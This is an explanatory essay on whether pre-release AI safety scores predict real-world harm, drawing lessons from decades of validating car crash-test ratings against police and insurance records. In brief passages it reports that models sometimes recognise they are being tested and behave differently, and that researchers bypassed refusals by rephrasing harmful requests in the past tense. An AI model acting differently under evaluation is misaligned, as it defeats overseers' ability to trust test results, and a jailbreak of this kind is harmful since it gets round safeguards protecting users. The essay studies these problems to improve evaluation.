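# Do pre-deployment AI safety test scores predict harms in the field? Lessons from the validation of crash tests

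## Crash ratings, AI safety scores and what it means to predict harm

A crash-test rating is a grade for a car model. A laboratory crashes a few cars of that model under fixed conditions, measures the forces on dummies in the seats, and converts the measurements into stars or a word such as "good". An AI safety score is a rougher equivalent for a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before release, the developer sends the model a set of test requests and counts the unacceptable responses. Car buyers, regulators and AI developers treat these results as evidence about future crashes and conversations.

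Data can settle whether crash ratings and AI safety scores predict harm. Researchers have compared crash ratings with records of real crashes for decades, and the ratings have predicted serious injuries fairly well. Few such comparisons exist for AI safety scores, and they are recent.

### The crash-test programmes

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has rated new cars since the late 1990s with the backing of several European governments and of motoring, consumer and insurance organisations. Euro NCAP says a full assessment uses at least six cars and destroys four of them. The crash dummies represent adults and children aged six and ten, and under rules that Euro NCAP (2025) announced for 2026, sled tests and computer simulations extend the assessment to more body sizes. Each car earns points in four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash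 safety. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the 100 crash-protection points into 40 for frontal impacts, 35 for side impacts, 5 for rear impacts and 20 for protecting pedestrians and other people outside the car. A car's weakest stage determines its final rating, from zero to five stars, so excellent airbags cannot make up for poor automatic braking. Euro NCAP tightens the criteria every three years, and each rating expires after six years.

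The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the US government's programme, which is also called NCAP and awards one to five stars. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph with a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel and one the size of a small woman in the passenger seat. In one side test, a 3,015-pound barrier on wheels hits the stationary car at 38.5 mph. In another, the car slides at 20 mph into a pole 25 centimetres across. To assess rollover risk, engineers measure how top-heavy the car is and drive it through a manoeuvre that might tip it. NHTSA converts the results into probabilities of injury, weights each by the share of real-world injuries caused by that type of crash, and compares the total with the average for all vehicles. A car gets five stars if its risk is much lower than average and one star if it is much higher.

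American car insurers fund the third programme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS's *About our tests* describes two frontal tests at 40 mph. In the "moderate overlap" test, 40% of the car's width strikes a barrier that crumples. In the "small overlap" test, 25% strikes a rigid barrier, and the impact largely misses the parts of the car that absorb energy. In a side test, a barrier weighing 4,200 pounds and shaped to do the damage an SUV would do hits the car at 37 mph. Besides reading the dummy's sensors, the engineers measure how far the cabin has caved in and put greasepaint on the dummy's head to see what it touched, because a near miss for a dummy could be an injury for a taller person. The IIHS frontal tests are harder on the car's structure because only part of its width hits the barrier, while NHTSA's full-width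 test is harder on belts and airbags.

### What an AI developer does before release

AI has no equivalent of the star rating. Developers combine several kinds of test and run most of them in-house. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on equal terms. Red-teaming is less standardized. People or automated systems play the attacker and look for weaknesses, for instance by rephrasing a request that the model has learned to refuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, notes that outside red teams also take part, often with limited access. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) sorts current tests by whether they examine capabilities or propensities, and both benchmarks and red-teaming can examine either. A capability is something the model can do,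 such as help with a computer intrusion, and a propensity is how it tends to behave, such as flattering or deceiving the user.

Thousands of responses are marked by a grader, which can be a person but is usually another AI model with written instructions on what counts as unacceptable. The choice of prompts (the requests that testers send) matters just as much. Challenging prompts are ones that earlier models answered badly, while representative prompts are sampled from ordinary use in proportion to how often each kind occurs, and most of them are harmless.

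Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model's release. One example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a summary of the model's safety, OpenAI reported that Astra responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to both challenging requests from real traffic and attacks by human red-teamers.

Developers release AI models with safeguards such as filters, monitors and account controls. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and it planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. When tests are run without such safeguards, as they often are, the score describes a different product from the one people use.

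### Ranking, direction and rate

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome measured later and separately. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes asking a developer to forecast how its model will do on a second set of tests that the developer cannot run beforehand. A developer who forecasts no better than chance does not understand the model, but accurate forecasts would show only that the developer can predict test results. Predictive validity for safety requires a field record, meaning data on what happened in real use, such as police reports, insurance claims, logs of real conversations and incident reports.

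Checking whether a score predicts harm also requires data on exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. If one car model has fifty serious injuries and another has twenty, we can't tell which is safer without knowing how many of each were on the road, or how many crashed. Exposure is the denominator of the injury rate, and the choice of denominator can change the result. Injuries per crash measure only how well a car protects people in a crash, while injuries per vehicle-year also reflect crashes that automatic braking prevented. For an AI model, the denominator might be conversations, single responses or users, and the harm rate of a model that people use for long unsupervised tasks will look different under each.

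Once an outcome and a denominator are defined, a score can support claims of different strength. The weakest is a ranking claim, that of two products, the one with the better score does less harm for the same exposure. Even this claim may hold only between similar products. NHTSA allows comparisons of frontal ratings only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other, because driving into a fixed barrier mimics a collision with a vehicle of equal weight. A ranking can also be coarse, and NHTSA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement* rules out naming a "safest" car among those with five stars.

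A claim about direction goes further, to whether a particular harm will become more or less common once a new product replaces an old one. The new model may be better overall but worse in one respect, so the score has to be accurate for each harm and stay accurate as users change what they ask for.

The most demanding claim states the rate itself, such as 10 bad responses in every 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that checked such forecasts after release, separates "directional accuracy" from "rate calibration" and calls calibration the most ambitious measure of success. Suppose an old model fails on 20% of a set of challenging prompts and its successor fails on 10%. The test may correctly predict that failures will fall, but it doesn't show whether the successor will fail once in a hundred real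 conversations or once in a hundred thousand. A perfect forecast of the rate would also get the direction right, but a merely good one may not when the change is small. If the old rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast 12 and the actual new rate 8, the forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5 but predicted a rise when the rate fell.

### From test to behaviour to harm

A safety test result is linked to injuries through the product's behaviour in use. In a car, the dummy's readings have to match how the structure, belts and airbags perform in crashes at other speeds and angles. That performance then has to show up in injuries, which also depend on the occupant's age and whether the belt was fastened. Either link can fail. IIHS reports that most of the side crashes that kill people in cars with a good side rating are more severe than its original side test. The test may have measured the cars'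 performance accurately, but it did not represent those more severe crashes.

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why an AI model's test results may not carry over to its behaviour in use: the tests may cover too few kinds of use, their prompts may come from a deliberately skewed sample of possible requests, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently. Tests can also understate how dangerous a model is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated tries. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish the minimum a model is capable of, but not the maximum.

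The link between behaviour and harm is weaker still. A user may ignore a dangerous answer, or a filter may block it. An answer that looks harmless to a grader may be bad advice for the person who asked, which is why *Safe for Whom?* argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link from evaluation results to real-world behaviour and harms as an unsolved problem, and adds that tests with representative numbers of human participants are still uncommon.

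The misbehaviour rate is the share of a model's responses in real use that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of bad behaviour. An incident is an event in real use that caused harm or nearly did. A developer who correctly forecasts the misbehaviour rate has tested the link from test to behaviour, but has not yet learned anything about incidents. Crash researchers can often skip the middle step and compare ratings directly with injuries, because police and hospitals record them.

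### Tests that reward good practice

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, explained that Euro NCAP's points were meant to indicate how far a manufacturer had applied best practice, "rather than predict the real-life crash outcome". They argued that Euro NCAP could not predict outcomes for individual cars even in theory, because the stars did not weight the different aspects of safety in a representative way. They did expect better scores to go with fewer injuries overall, and they found that pattern for severe and fatal injuries in Swedish crash data. They declined to call this proof of predictive value, because manufacturers with high safety standards generally do well in the tests anyway, and a car designed purely for the tests might do worse on the road. Euro NCAP now makes a stronger claim, describing its programme as evaluating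 "the likelihood of serious injury or death" across common types of crash.

Whether a crash test has failed depends on its purpose. A test meant to forecast harm fails if cars with the same stars injure people at very different rates. A test meant to reward good practice can still succeed despite those differences, but it fails if the points go to features that protect nobody, or if pursuing points makes cars worse in other kinds of crash. Lie and Tingvall wanted continuous monitoring of real crashes for that reason. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, about half of vehicles were rated marginal or poor when the original moderate overlap ratings began in 1995, and virtually all have since come to earn a good rating. The original test is now useless for ranking new cars, but it achieved what IIHS calls its ultimate goal of getting manufacturers to build safer ones.

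Red-teaming is also used both to find flaws and to forecast harm. A red team succeeds if it finds a flaw in time for the developer to fix it, however often the flaw occurs in ordinary use, and it would be unfair to fault a stress test for missing a rate it never estimated. The problem is that other people then use the results as forecasts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) observes that regulators have begun to treat pre-release evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight decisions. It argues that such tests are informative and that the useful question is which propositions a given result can establish. It also argues that existing public benchmarks could already be large enough to support a certificate of safety for frequent harms.

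A test of 520 prompts would probably detect a common failure but miss a rare one. If a model caused harm on 1% of prompts, it would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure only about once in 190 attempts, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a rate that high. If the rate were one in 100,000, the model would pass more than 99 times in 100, yet it would still produce many harmful responses over millions of conversations a day. OpenAI similarly cautions in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

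### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They trace the gap to three limitations, one of which is that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to. A multiple-choice test, for example, may let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the model's score.

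Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. The report cites models that researchers had trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report also cites a medical study that provides more direct evidence because it drew on more than 300,000 real interactions. In that study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

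Test suites also cannot anticipate every way of failing. Researchers got past some models' refusals just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

These examples establish that there is a gap between test scores and harm in the field, but they don't show how wide it is for a given harm, or whether a score that gets the rate of harm wrong might still rank systems correctly. A test that "does not reliably predict" harm could be off by a factor of two or worthless, and telling which requires a record of harms in the field and a fair method of comparison.

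## How a crash rating is checked against police reports

The simplest way to check a crash rating would be to count the people hurt in highly rated cars and in poorly rated ones. Police files are the largest source for such a count, but they leave out cars that haven't crashed and often leave out mild crashes. *Quality Criteria for the Safety Assessment of Cars Based on Real-World Crashes* (Newstead, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) reports that people in Britain generally report a crash to the police only when it injures someone. If a car protects its driver well enough that nobody is hurt, the crash may never enter the file. Reporting habits also differ by country. About 48% of the drivers in the British file had injuries, against 62% in the French one, and Newstead and colleagues thought it likelier that mild French crashes went unreported than that French crashes were so much worse.

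Police also seldom know how hard the cars hit. *Folksam car model safety ratings 2001*, which describes a Swedish insurer's ratings based on real crashes, calls this probably the most complicated factor to equalise between car models. Investigators can reconstruct a crash or read an on-board recorder, but not for the thousands of crashes that a rating needs.

People who seek out a car with a good rating may also drive more slowly or be more careful about wearing seat belts. If they do, a plain count of injuries makes the car look safer than it is, because some of the injuries were avoided by the driver's caution.

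### Two drivers in one crash

The paired comparison accounts for the severity of a crash without measuring it. When two cars collide, both drivers are in the same place, weather and closing speed, so the other driver's injuries can indicate how violent the crash was.

Leonard Evans published the original version of the method in 1986, and researchers still use it. Abrams and Bass (2024) used it in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* to study whether women die more often than men in comparable crashes. They took cars carrying a similar passenger, such as a man in the front right seat. For the cars driven by women, they divided the number of drivers killed by the number of those passengers killed. They did the same for the cars driven by men, then divided the first ratio by the second to cancel out the passengers' risk. By 1992 Swedish researchers had adapted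 the method to collisions between cars.

Lie and Tingvall applied it to Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. The police had classed each driver as unhurt, slightly injured, severely injured (which typically meant a hospital admission) or dead. For each Euro NCAP star rating, Lie and Tingvall took the two-car crashes involving a car with that rating, which they called the case car, and sorted them into four groups:

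- x1: both drivers injured
- x2: only the case car's driver injured
- x3: only the other driver injured
- x4: neither driver injured

The relative risk is the number of crashes that injured the case car's driver divided by the number that injured the other driver:

R = (x1 + x2) / (x1 + x3)

An R of 1 means the two drivers fared equally well on average, and a lower R means the case car's driver fared better. The "other" cars are a sample of all cars on Swedish roads, so every star group is compared against the same mix of cars.

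The formula leaves out x4, which is fortunate because crashes that hurt nobody usually leave no data. Cummings and McKnight (2004) explain in *Analysis of matched cohort data* why the omission does not affect the ratio. The case driver's risk is (x1 + x2) divided by the total number of crashes, and the other driver's risk is (x1 + x3) divided by the same total, which cancels when one risk is divided by the other. For example, two-star cars had 226 crashes in which at least one driver suffered a severe or fatal injury. If there were another 10,000 in which neither did, the case drivers' risk would be 1.32% and the other drivers' 1.43%, a ratio of 0.92. With 100,000 such crashes, both risks would fall to about a tenth of that, but the ratio would still be 0.92. Without x4, however, we can't calculate the absolute risks. R shows that the case drivers were 8% less likely to suffer a severe or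 fatal injury than the other drivers, but not whether either risk was one in fifty or one in a thousand.

R includes x1, the number of crashes that injure both drivers, even though those crashes favour neither car. Without x1, it would be x2 divided by x3, an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences when injuries are common. For three-star cars, the odds ratio is 59/140, or 0.42, while R is 0.61.

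These are Lie and Tingvall's counts for severe and fatal injuries, with R before and after a correction for the weight of the cars:

| Case cars | x1 | x2 | x3 | R | R corrected for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 343 | 411 | 473 | 754/816 = 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 55 | 80 | 91 | 135/146 = 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 68 | 59 | 140 | 127/208 = 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 20 | 11 | 28 | 31/48 = 0.65 | 0.70 |

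The table has no row for one star, because the only car with that rating was not on sale in Sweden, and no row for five stars, because no car had yet earned them. Even the unrated cars came out slightly below 1. They were all from the 1994 model year or later, while their opponents could be of any age, so they probably had an advantage from being newer.

Before the correction, three-star cars look much better than two-star cars, but four-star cars look slightly worse than three-star cars because of differences in weight.

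### Taking out the weight

In a collision between two cars, the lighter one undergoes the larger change of speed. If v is the speed at which the cars close on each other, and M1 and M2 are their masses, the first car's speed changes by

v × M2 / (M1 + M2)

The average three-star car in the study weighed 1,450 kg and its average opponent 1,297 kg. If two such cars met at a closing speed of 100 km/h, the three-star car's speed would change by about 47 km/h and the other car's by about 53 km/h. Extra weight therefore lowers R both by protecting the heavier car's driver and by increasing the risk of injury to the lighter car's driver.

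From 15,901 crashes, Lie and Tingvall estimated that a driver's risk of injury changed by 7% for every 100 kg that a car's weight differed from the average. Three-star cars were 153 kg heavier than the cars they collided with, which gives a correction factor of 1.07^1.53, or about 1.11. Lie and Tingvall multiplied R by this factor twice. The first correction removes the harm that the extra weight did to the other driver and raises R from 0.61 to 0.68. The second removes the protection the weight gave the car's own driver and raises R to 0.75.

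A buyer might prefer the 0.68 figure, because a heavy car protects its occupants better, at least in a collision with a lighter one. But the barrier test doesn't measure that protection, so 0.75 is the fair figure for judging whether the test predicts injuries.

Four-star cars were only 58 kg heavier than their opponents, so their R rose less, from 0.65 to 0.70. The star groups were then in the expected order, with R values of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70.

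Lie and Tingvall then plotted the three corrected values against each group's average Euro NCAP score and fitted a straight line. In the middle of the two-, three- and four-star bands, R on that line is 0.90, 0.78 and 0.66. They describe this as a 12% reduction in risk per star, but R falls by 0.12 each time, which is 13% of the two-star value and 15% of the three-star value. They also concluded that three- and four-star cars were about 30% safer than two-star and unrated ones. That is close to the raw gap, but after the correction for weight, R is only 21% lower for four-star cars than for two-star cars.

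### How far to trust the Swedish result

Only 59 of the crashes with a severe or fatal injury involved a four-star car. Lie and Tingvall give the four-star R a standard deviation of 0.03, which looks far too small for so few crashes. The variance formula that Abrams and Bass use for such ratios gives a 95% range of about 0.47 to 0.89 for the uncorrected R, which contains the entire range for three-star cars (0.52 to 0.72). By the same formula, the corrected gap between two-star and four-star cars could be due to chance. The gap between the better-rated cars and the unrated ones is more reliable, because the unrated group had 1,227 crashes.

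Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall repeated the analysis in *Comparison of Euro NCAP Test Results with Folksam Car Model Safety Ratings*, with 183 four-star crashes, and again found 12% per star. The police reports came from nearly the same years, so this was more a larger sample than an independent confirmation. The corrected values were 0.95 for two stars, 0.77 for three and 0.76 for four, so almost all of the improvement came between two stars and three, not evenly across the stars as the 12% figure suggests.

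When Lie and Tingvall added slight injuries to the count, the number of stars made no difference. The corrected R was 1.06 for two-star cars, 1.12 for three-star cars and 1.04 for four-star cars. They took this as a sign that Euro NCAP, and car design generally, concentrated on severe injuries. They were still worried, because police files count most neck injuries as minor, and some of those injuries cause trouble for years. They were able to find this weakness without concluding that the ratings were worthless because they measured severe injuries both separately and together with slight ones.

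The result also applies only to groups of cars. Lie and Tingvall pooled all models with the same number of stars, regardless of size, because Sweden had too few crashes to divide the cars further. Even with an average fall of 12% per star, some four-star models could be no safer than the average two-star car, which supports Lie and Tingvall's caution about individual models.

Pairing also leaves some biases in place. R falls when the case car protects its own driver better, but also when it does more damage to the other car. A car with a very stiff front could therefore look safe partly because it injures more people in the other car. Lie and colleagues call this property aggressivity. They did not adjust for it because earlier work had found that it mattered less than weight.

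The date of the crashes also matters because cars on the road get safer every year. A model whose crashes happened ten years ago collided with cars that were less safe than today's. Lie and colleagues put the improvement at 1.5% a year, which would make that model look about 15% better than it should, and they corrected for this in the second study.

The two drivers in a crash share the impact, so it doesn't matter which of them was speeding, but one may be wearing a belt and the other not. Lie and Tingvall thought systematic differences in belt use were an unlikely source of error, though they offered no data. The drivers may also differ in sex. In *Paired-Comparison Study*, a German analysis of head-on crashes, Pastor found that women had nearly twice the injury risk of men, so a model that sells mainly to women will have a higher R even if it protects its drivers as well as other models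 do.

Researchers can adjust for such differences with regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once. Newstead and colleagues did this for two-car crashes. Their main measure of injury risk was the chance that the case driver was hurt, given that at least one of the two drivers was, or (x1 + x2) / (x1 + x2 + x3) in Lie and Tingvall's notation. They adjusted it for the driver's age and sex and the type of junction, and in Britain they used the speed limit as a rough stand-in for impact speed.

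Stricter pairing makes the comparison fairer but leaves far fewer crashes to compare. Pastor wanted head-on crashes between two rated cars, since those come closest to giving both drivers the same impact. He started with 212,672 crashes that involved at least one car tested by Euro NCAP. Of these, 17,962 were head-on, and in 1,963 of those Euro NCAP had tested both cars. Someone died or was severely injured in 495 of the 1,963. In 174 of the 495, the two drivers had equally bad injuries, so those crashes could not show which car was better. In another 101, the cars had the same number of stars. That left 220 crashes, about one in a thousand of the original total.

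### Deaths per crash and deaths per registered car

Lie and Tingvall's method also excludes all single-car crashes, because they have no opposing driver for comparison. American researchers have much larger data files and more often calculate a death rate. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, calculated this rate using two different measures of exposure.

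Both rates had the same numerator, the number of drivers who died between 2000 and 2009 after an impact on the left side of the car, where American drivers sit. Teoh and Lund took these deaths from the US government's census of all fatal crashes on public roads. They counted 150 in cars that IIHS had rated good for protecting the driver.

The first rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of drivers involved in police-reported left-side crashes. Good-rated cars had 163,657 such drivers, which gives 92 deaths per 100,000. This denominator removes differences in how often cars crash, because a model whose owners drive little or drive carefully has fewer crashes as well as fewer deaths.

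Once the drivers are in a crash, they still differ in how easily they die. In Teoh and Lund's data, drivers aged 65 or over were about twice as likely to be killed in a left-side crash as those aged 30 to 64, so a car popular with retired people would look dangerous. They dealt with this by logistic regression, a form of regression for outcomes that either happen or don't. If p is the probability that the driver dies, the model has the form

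log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + rating + age + sex + vehicle type + weight

Each term after the constant stands for a number estimated from the data. The number for "good", for example, is the difference in the log-odds of death between a good car and a poor one when the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight are the same. Raising e to that number gives an odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of risks because death is rare even in these crashes. If the ratings had merely reflected who drove which car, adjusting for these factors would have pulled the odds ratio towards 1, but it moved only from 0.24 to 0.30. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) used the same design for a newer test and also adjusted for the number of vehicles in the crash.

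This model still omits impact speed. Teoh and Lund acknowledge that drivers of poorly rated cars may get into more serious crashes, and that age and sex only partly capture a person's willingness to take risks. The number of crashes in the denominator is also an estimate, because the government samples about 50,000 reported crashes a year and scales them up to about six million. Teoh and Lund set a stricter threshold for statistical significance to allow for that. Crash prevention can also distort the rate. If automatic braking eliminates mostly mild collisions, the remaining crashes are worse on average, and deaths per crash can rise even though the car has become safer.

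For the second rate, Teoh and Lund divided the same deaths by registered vehicle-years. A vehicle-year is one vehicle registered for one year (IIHS, *Driver death rates by make and model*). The good-rated cars had 34.5 million vehicle-years and 4.35 deaths per million. This rate doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police after a minor crash. It can also cover passengers, about whom the sample of reported crashes has little information.

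But a rating can then get credit for crashes that something else prevented. Teoh and Lund give the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Cars with good side ratings might also be more likely to have it, and the registration files didn't show which cars did, so Teoh and Lund couldn't use them to separate its effect from that of the rating. The registered owner also may not have been the person driving. IIHS adjusts the death rates it publishes for individual models to account for drivers' age and sex, but not for how fast they drive or how many miles they cover, according to its *Driver death rates remain high among small cars*.

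Calculating a death rate for a single model also takes a lot of exposure. IIHS publishes one only if the model has at least 100,000 registered vehicle-years or 20 deaths over four years. At a rate of 4.35 per million vehicle-years, a model with 100,000 vehicle-years would be expected to have about 0.4 deaths of the kind that Teoh and Lund studied. IIHS enlarges the sample by adding earlier model years with the same design. For the latest rates, which are for 2023 models, IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* reports including model years as far back as 2020.

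Calculating both rates is useful because they have different weaknesses. Teoh and Lund found almost the same gap between good and poor cars either way, 73% per crash and 75% per vehicle-year. If good cars had done better because their owners were careful and seldom crashed, the gap per crash should have been clearly smaller. Drivers of poor cars may still have had more severe crashes, which would raise both rates. To account for crash severity, researchers have to compare two drivers in the same crash. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) checked the IIHS frontal test using both same-crash comparisons and death rates per registered vehicle. The death rates per registered vehicle for cars rated acceptable or marginal did not always fall between those for good and poor cars. In fatal collisions between a rated and an unrated car, the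 risk to the driver of the rated car fell steadily from poor to marginal to acceptable to good.

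## What the crash and insurance records showed

The IIHS frontal test predicted deaths best in crashes that resembled it. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* estimated that, in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, a driver's odds of dying were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a confidence interval of 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the odds were only 34% lower, and that difference could have been due to chance.

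The smaller figure includes crashes in which a better front end does little for the driver, such as those where the car is hit in the door, so it doesn't show that the test failed. Buyers can't choose how they will crash, so the smaller figure is more useful to them. The effect also differed by type of vehicle. In frontal crashes, driver death rates were 23% lower in cars rated good than in cars rated poor. The difference was 39% for minivans and 60% for midsize SUVs.

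*Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk* (Harless and Hoffer, 2007) reports that earlier research on NHTSA's frontal test had found the same pattern. Studies of crashes very similar to the laboratory test generally found that its results predicted real risk, while studies of other crashes found no support for this, or limited support with important inconsistencies.

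Dilution probably also explains some of the modest results for the newer small overlap test. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that IIHS added the test in 2012 because people were still dying in frontal crashes in vehicles rated good in the older test. Teoh and Monfort found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the new test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal impact than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The figure was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% difference could have been due to chance. The ratings therefore mainly separated good and acceptable vehicles from marginal and poor ones.

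Teoh and Monfort counted deaths in all frontal impacts, but the test represents only impacts to the outer edge of the front. If one in four frontal deaths came from such a crash, and the test affected no other deaths, a 12% fall in the total would mean that deaths in those crashes had fallen by nearly half. The vehicles rated poor in this study were also better than those rated poor in the 1990s, since manufacturers had already improved them for the older test. Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* reports that the advantage of vehicles rated good shrank to 6% when the researchers counted every type of crash.

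### The side test and its parts

Teoh and Lund found a much larger effect for the IIHS side test. After they adjusted for the driver and the vehicle, drivers struck on their own side were 70% less likely to die in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor. The reduction was 64% for vehicles rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal, and all three results were statistically significant. Every vehicle in the study had side airbags for the head and torso, so these differences were in addition to any benefit from the airbags.

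That orderly result depended on which version of the rating they used. The published rating combines readings from a dummy in the driver's seat and another in the back. Teoh and Lund also calculated a rating from the driver's results alone, which moved many vehicles from poor to marginal. The table gives driver deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes, before any adjustment:

| Rating | Published rating | Driver-only rating |
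|---|---|---|
| Good | 91 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 135 | 136 |
| Marginal | 126 | 190 |
| Poor | 277 | 347 |

Under the published rating, drivers of vehicles rated acceptable died slightly more often than drivers of vehicles rated marginal. One plausible reason is that the rating covers two seats, so it is a less precise guide to the risk in the driver's seat. Chance alone could also have reversed the order, because there were only 32 driver deaths in the marginal group and 46 in the acceptable group.

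Teoh and Lund then tested which parts of the rating predicted deaths. The odds of death were 78% lower in vehicles with a good structure rating than in those with a poor one. This rating depends on how far the crash pushes in the pillar between the front and rear doors. A good rating for the forces on the dummy's torso was associated with 58% lower odds. When Teoh and Lund put all the components into one model, the reduction for a good structure rating grew to 87%, while the reduction for a good torso rating shrank to 23% and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the torso readings had predicted deaths only because a strong structure improves them too.

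Similarly, for drivers with a belt and an airbag in frontal crashes, shoulder belt tension during the test seems to predict real chest injuries better than the dummy's chest readings do. Validating an overall rating therefore doesn't validate each measurement behind it, because the rating can predict harm even when some of those measurements add nothing.

### Five stars against two

Once Swedish researchers could compare five-star cars with two-star cars, they found that the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 23% lower in the five-star cars, plus or minus 8 percentage points. The risk of death was 68% lower, but the margin of error was 32 points. A later analysis of 202,360 two-car crashes in Swedish police reports found almost the same difference for serious and fatal injuries (22%, plus or minus 4 points) and a smaller one for deaths (40%, plus or minus 16 points).

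These results agree with the early Swedish finding in direction but not in size. Three steps of 12% would have lowered the risk by about 32%. Monash University's *Ratings & fleet analysis* describes British and German police data that also suggest cars with more stars protect better on average.

A British study of 1,259 people in frontal crashes much like Euro NCAP's test found no significant relationship between the scores and either deaths or severe injuries. But its estimates were too imprecise to settle much because, as in Pastor's German study, strict matching left too few severe injuries to analyze. In one comparison, the odds of a severe head injury for drivers of cars with a worse head-protection score were 0.6 times those for drivers of the best-scoring cars, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7, so the true difference could have been large in either direction.

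### Disability and whiplash

Police officers classify injuries soon after a crash, before anyone knows which will last. Insurers know more because they pay for treatment and lost function. Lie and colleagues therefore compared Euro NCAP star ratings with both police reports and claims at the Swedish insurer Folksam.

They used an estimate of how likely each injured driver was to die or to be left with a permanent disability of at least 10% on the scale that Swedish insurers use. The estimate starts from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which 1 is a minor injury and 6 a fatal one. Earlier researchers had followed 12,000 injured people for at least five years and worked out how often each kind of injury became a permanent disability. A minor neck injury did so in 5% of cases and a minor chest injury in 0.1%. For a driver with several injuries, the combined risk is

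r + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2)…]

where r is the risk of death and each d is the disability risk of one injury. A driver with a minor neck injury (5%) and a level-2 leg injury (15%) who was in no danger of dying would have a risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%.

The average risk for an injured driver was 5.1% in two-star cars, 4.7% in three-star cars and 4.5% in four-star cars. Lie and colleagues multiplied these averages by the relative risk of being injured at all, which was 1.08 in all three groups. The product fell by 7% per star, entirely because injuries were less serious in cars with more stars.

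When Lie and colleagues left out minor neck injuries, the averages were 4.2%, 2.8% and 2.2%, a fall of 26% per star. This steeper fall is based on few people, with only 27 injured drivers left in the four-star group. Still, minor neck injuries accounted for most of the estimated harm that remained in four-star cars. The estimated risks for the 110 injured drivers of these cars add up to 4.9 expected deaths or disabilities, or 0.6 without minor neck injuries.

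Most of the lasting harm in the best cars therefore came from an injury that Euro NCAP did not test for. The police reports had contained signs of this gap, but no one could measure its size from them.

Euro NCAP added whiplash tests in 2009. A machine jolts a seat forward on a sled, as if another car had hit it from behind, while sensors measure how the dummy's head and neck move. In *Evaluation of the Euro NCAP Whiplash Protocol Using Real-World Crash Data*, Kullgren, Fildes and colleagues checked the tests against Folksam's insurance claims from 1998 to 2013. They began with 13,389 drivers who had reported whiplash symptoms. Only 1,266 of them had been in cars with test results, and 52 of those had a permanent impairment. Doctors had become stricter about what counted as permanent, so Kullgren and colleagues increased the weight of later cases by 11% for each year.

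Cars with better test scores had a lower share of permanent impairments, and the same was true under two other whiplash protocols. The prediction was weak for individual drivers. Given one driver with a permanent impairment and one without, a model that used the car's score and the driver's age and sex would have given the impaired driver the higher risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kullgren and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and could not tell which of the three protocols was best.

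The data also included only people who had reported symptoms, so the outcome measure would not count cases where a seat prevented symptoms altogether.

American insurers had more claims but knew less about each one. IIHS's *Neck injury risk is lower if seats and head restraints are rated* (2008) describes a study of about 3,000 claims for cars and SUVs that were struck from behind. The percentages of drivers with neck injuries were as follows:

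| Rating of seat and head restraint | Any neck injury | Neck injury lasting three months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| Acceptable | 21.1% | 4.7% |
| Marginal | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Poor | 19.2% | 5.8% |

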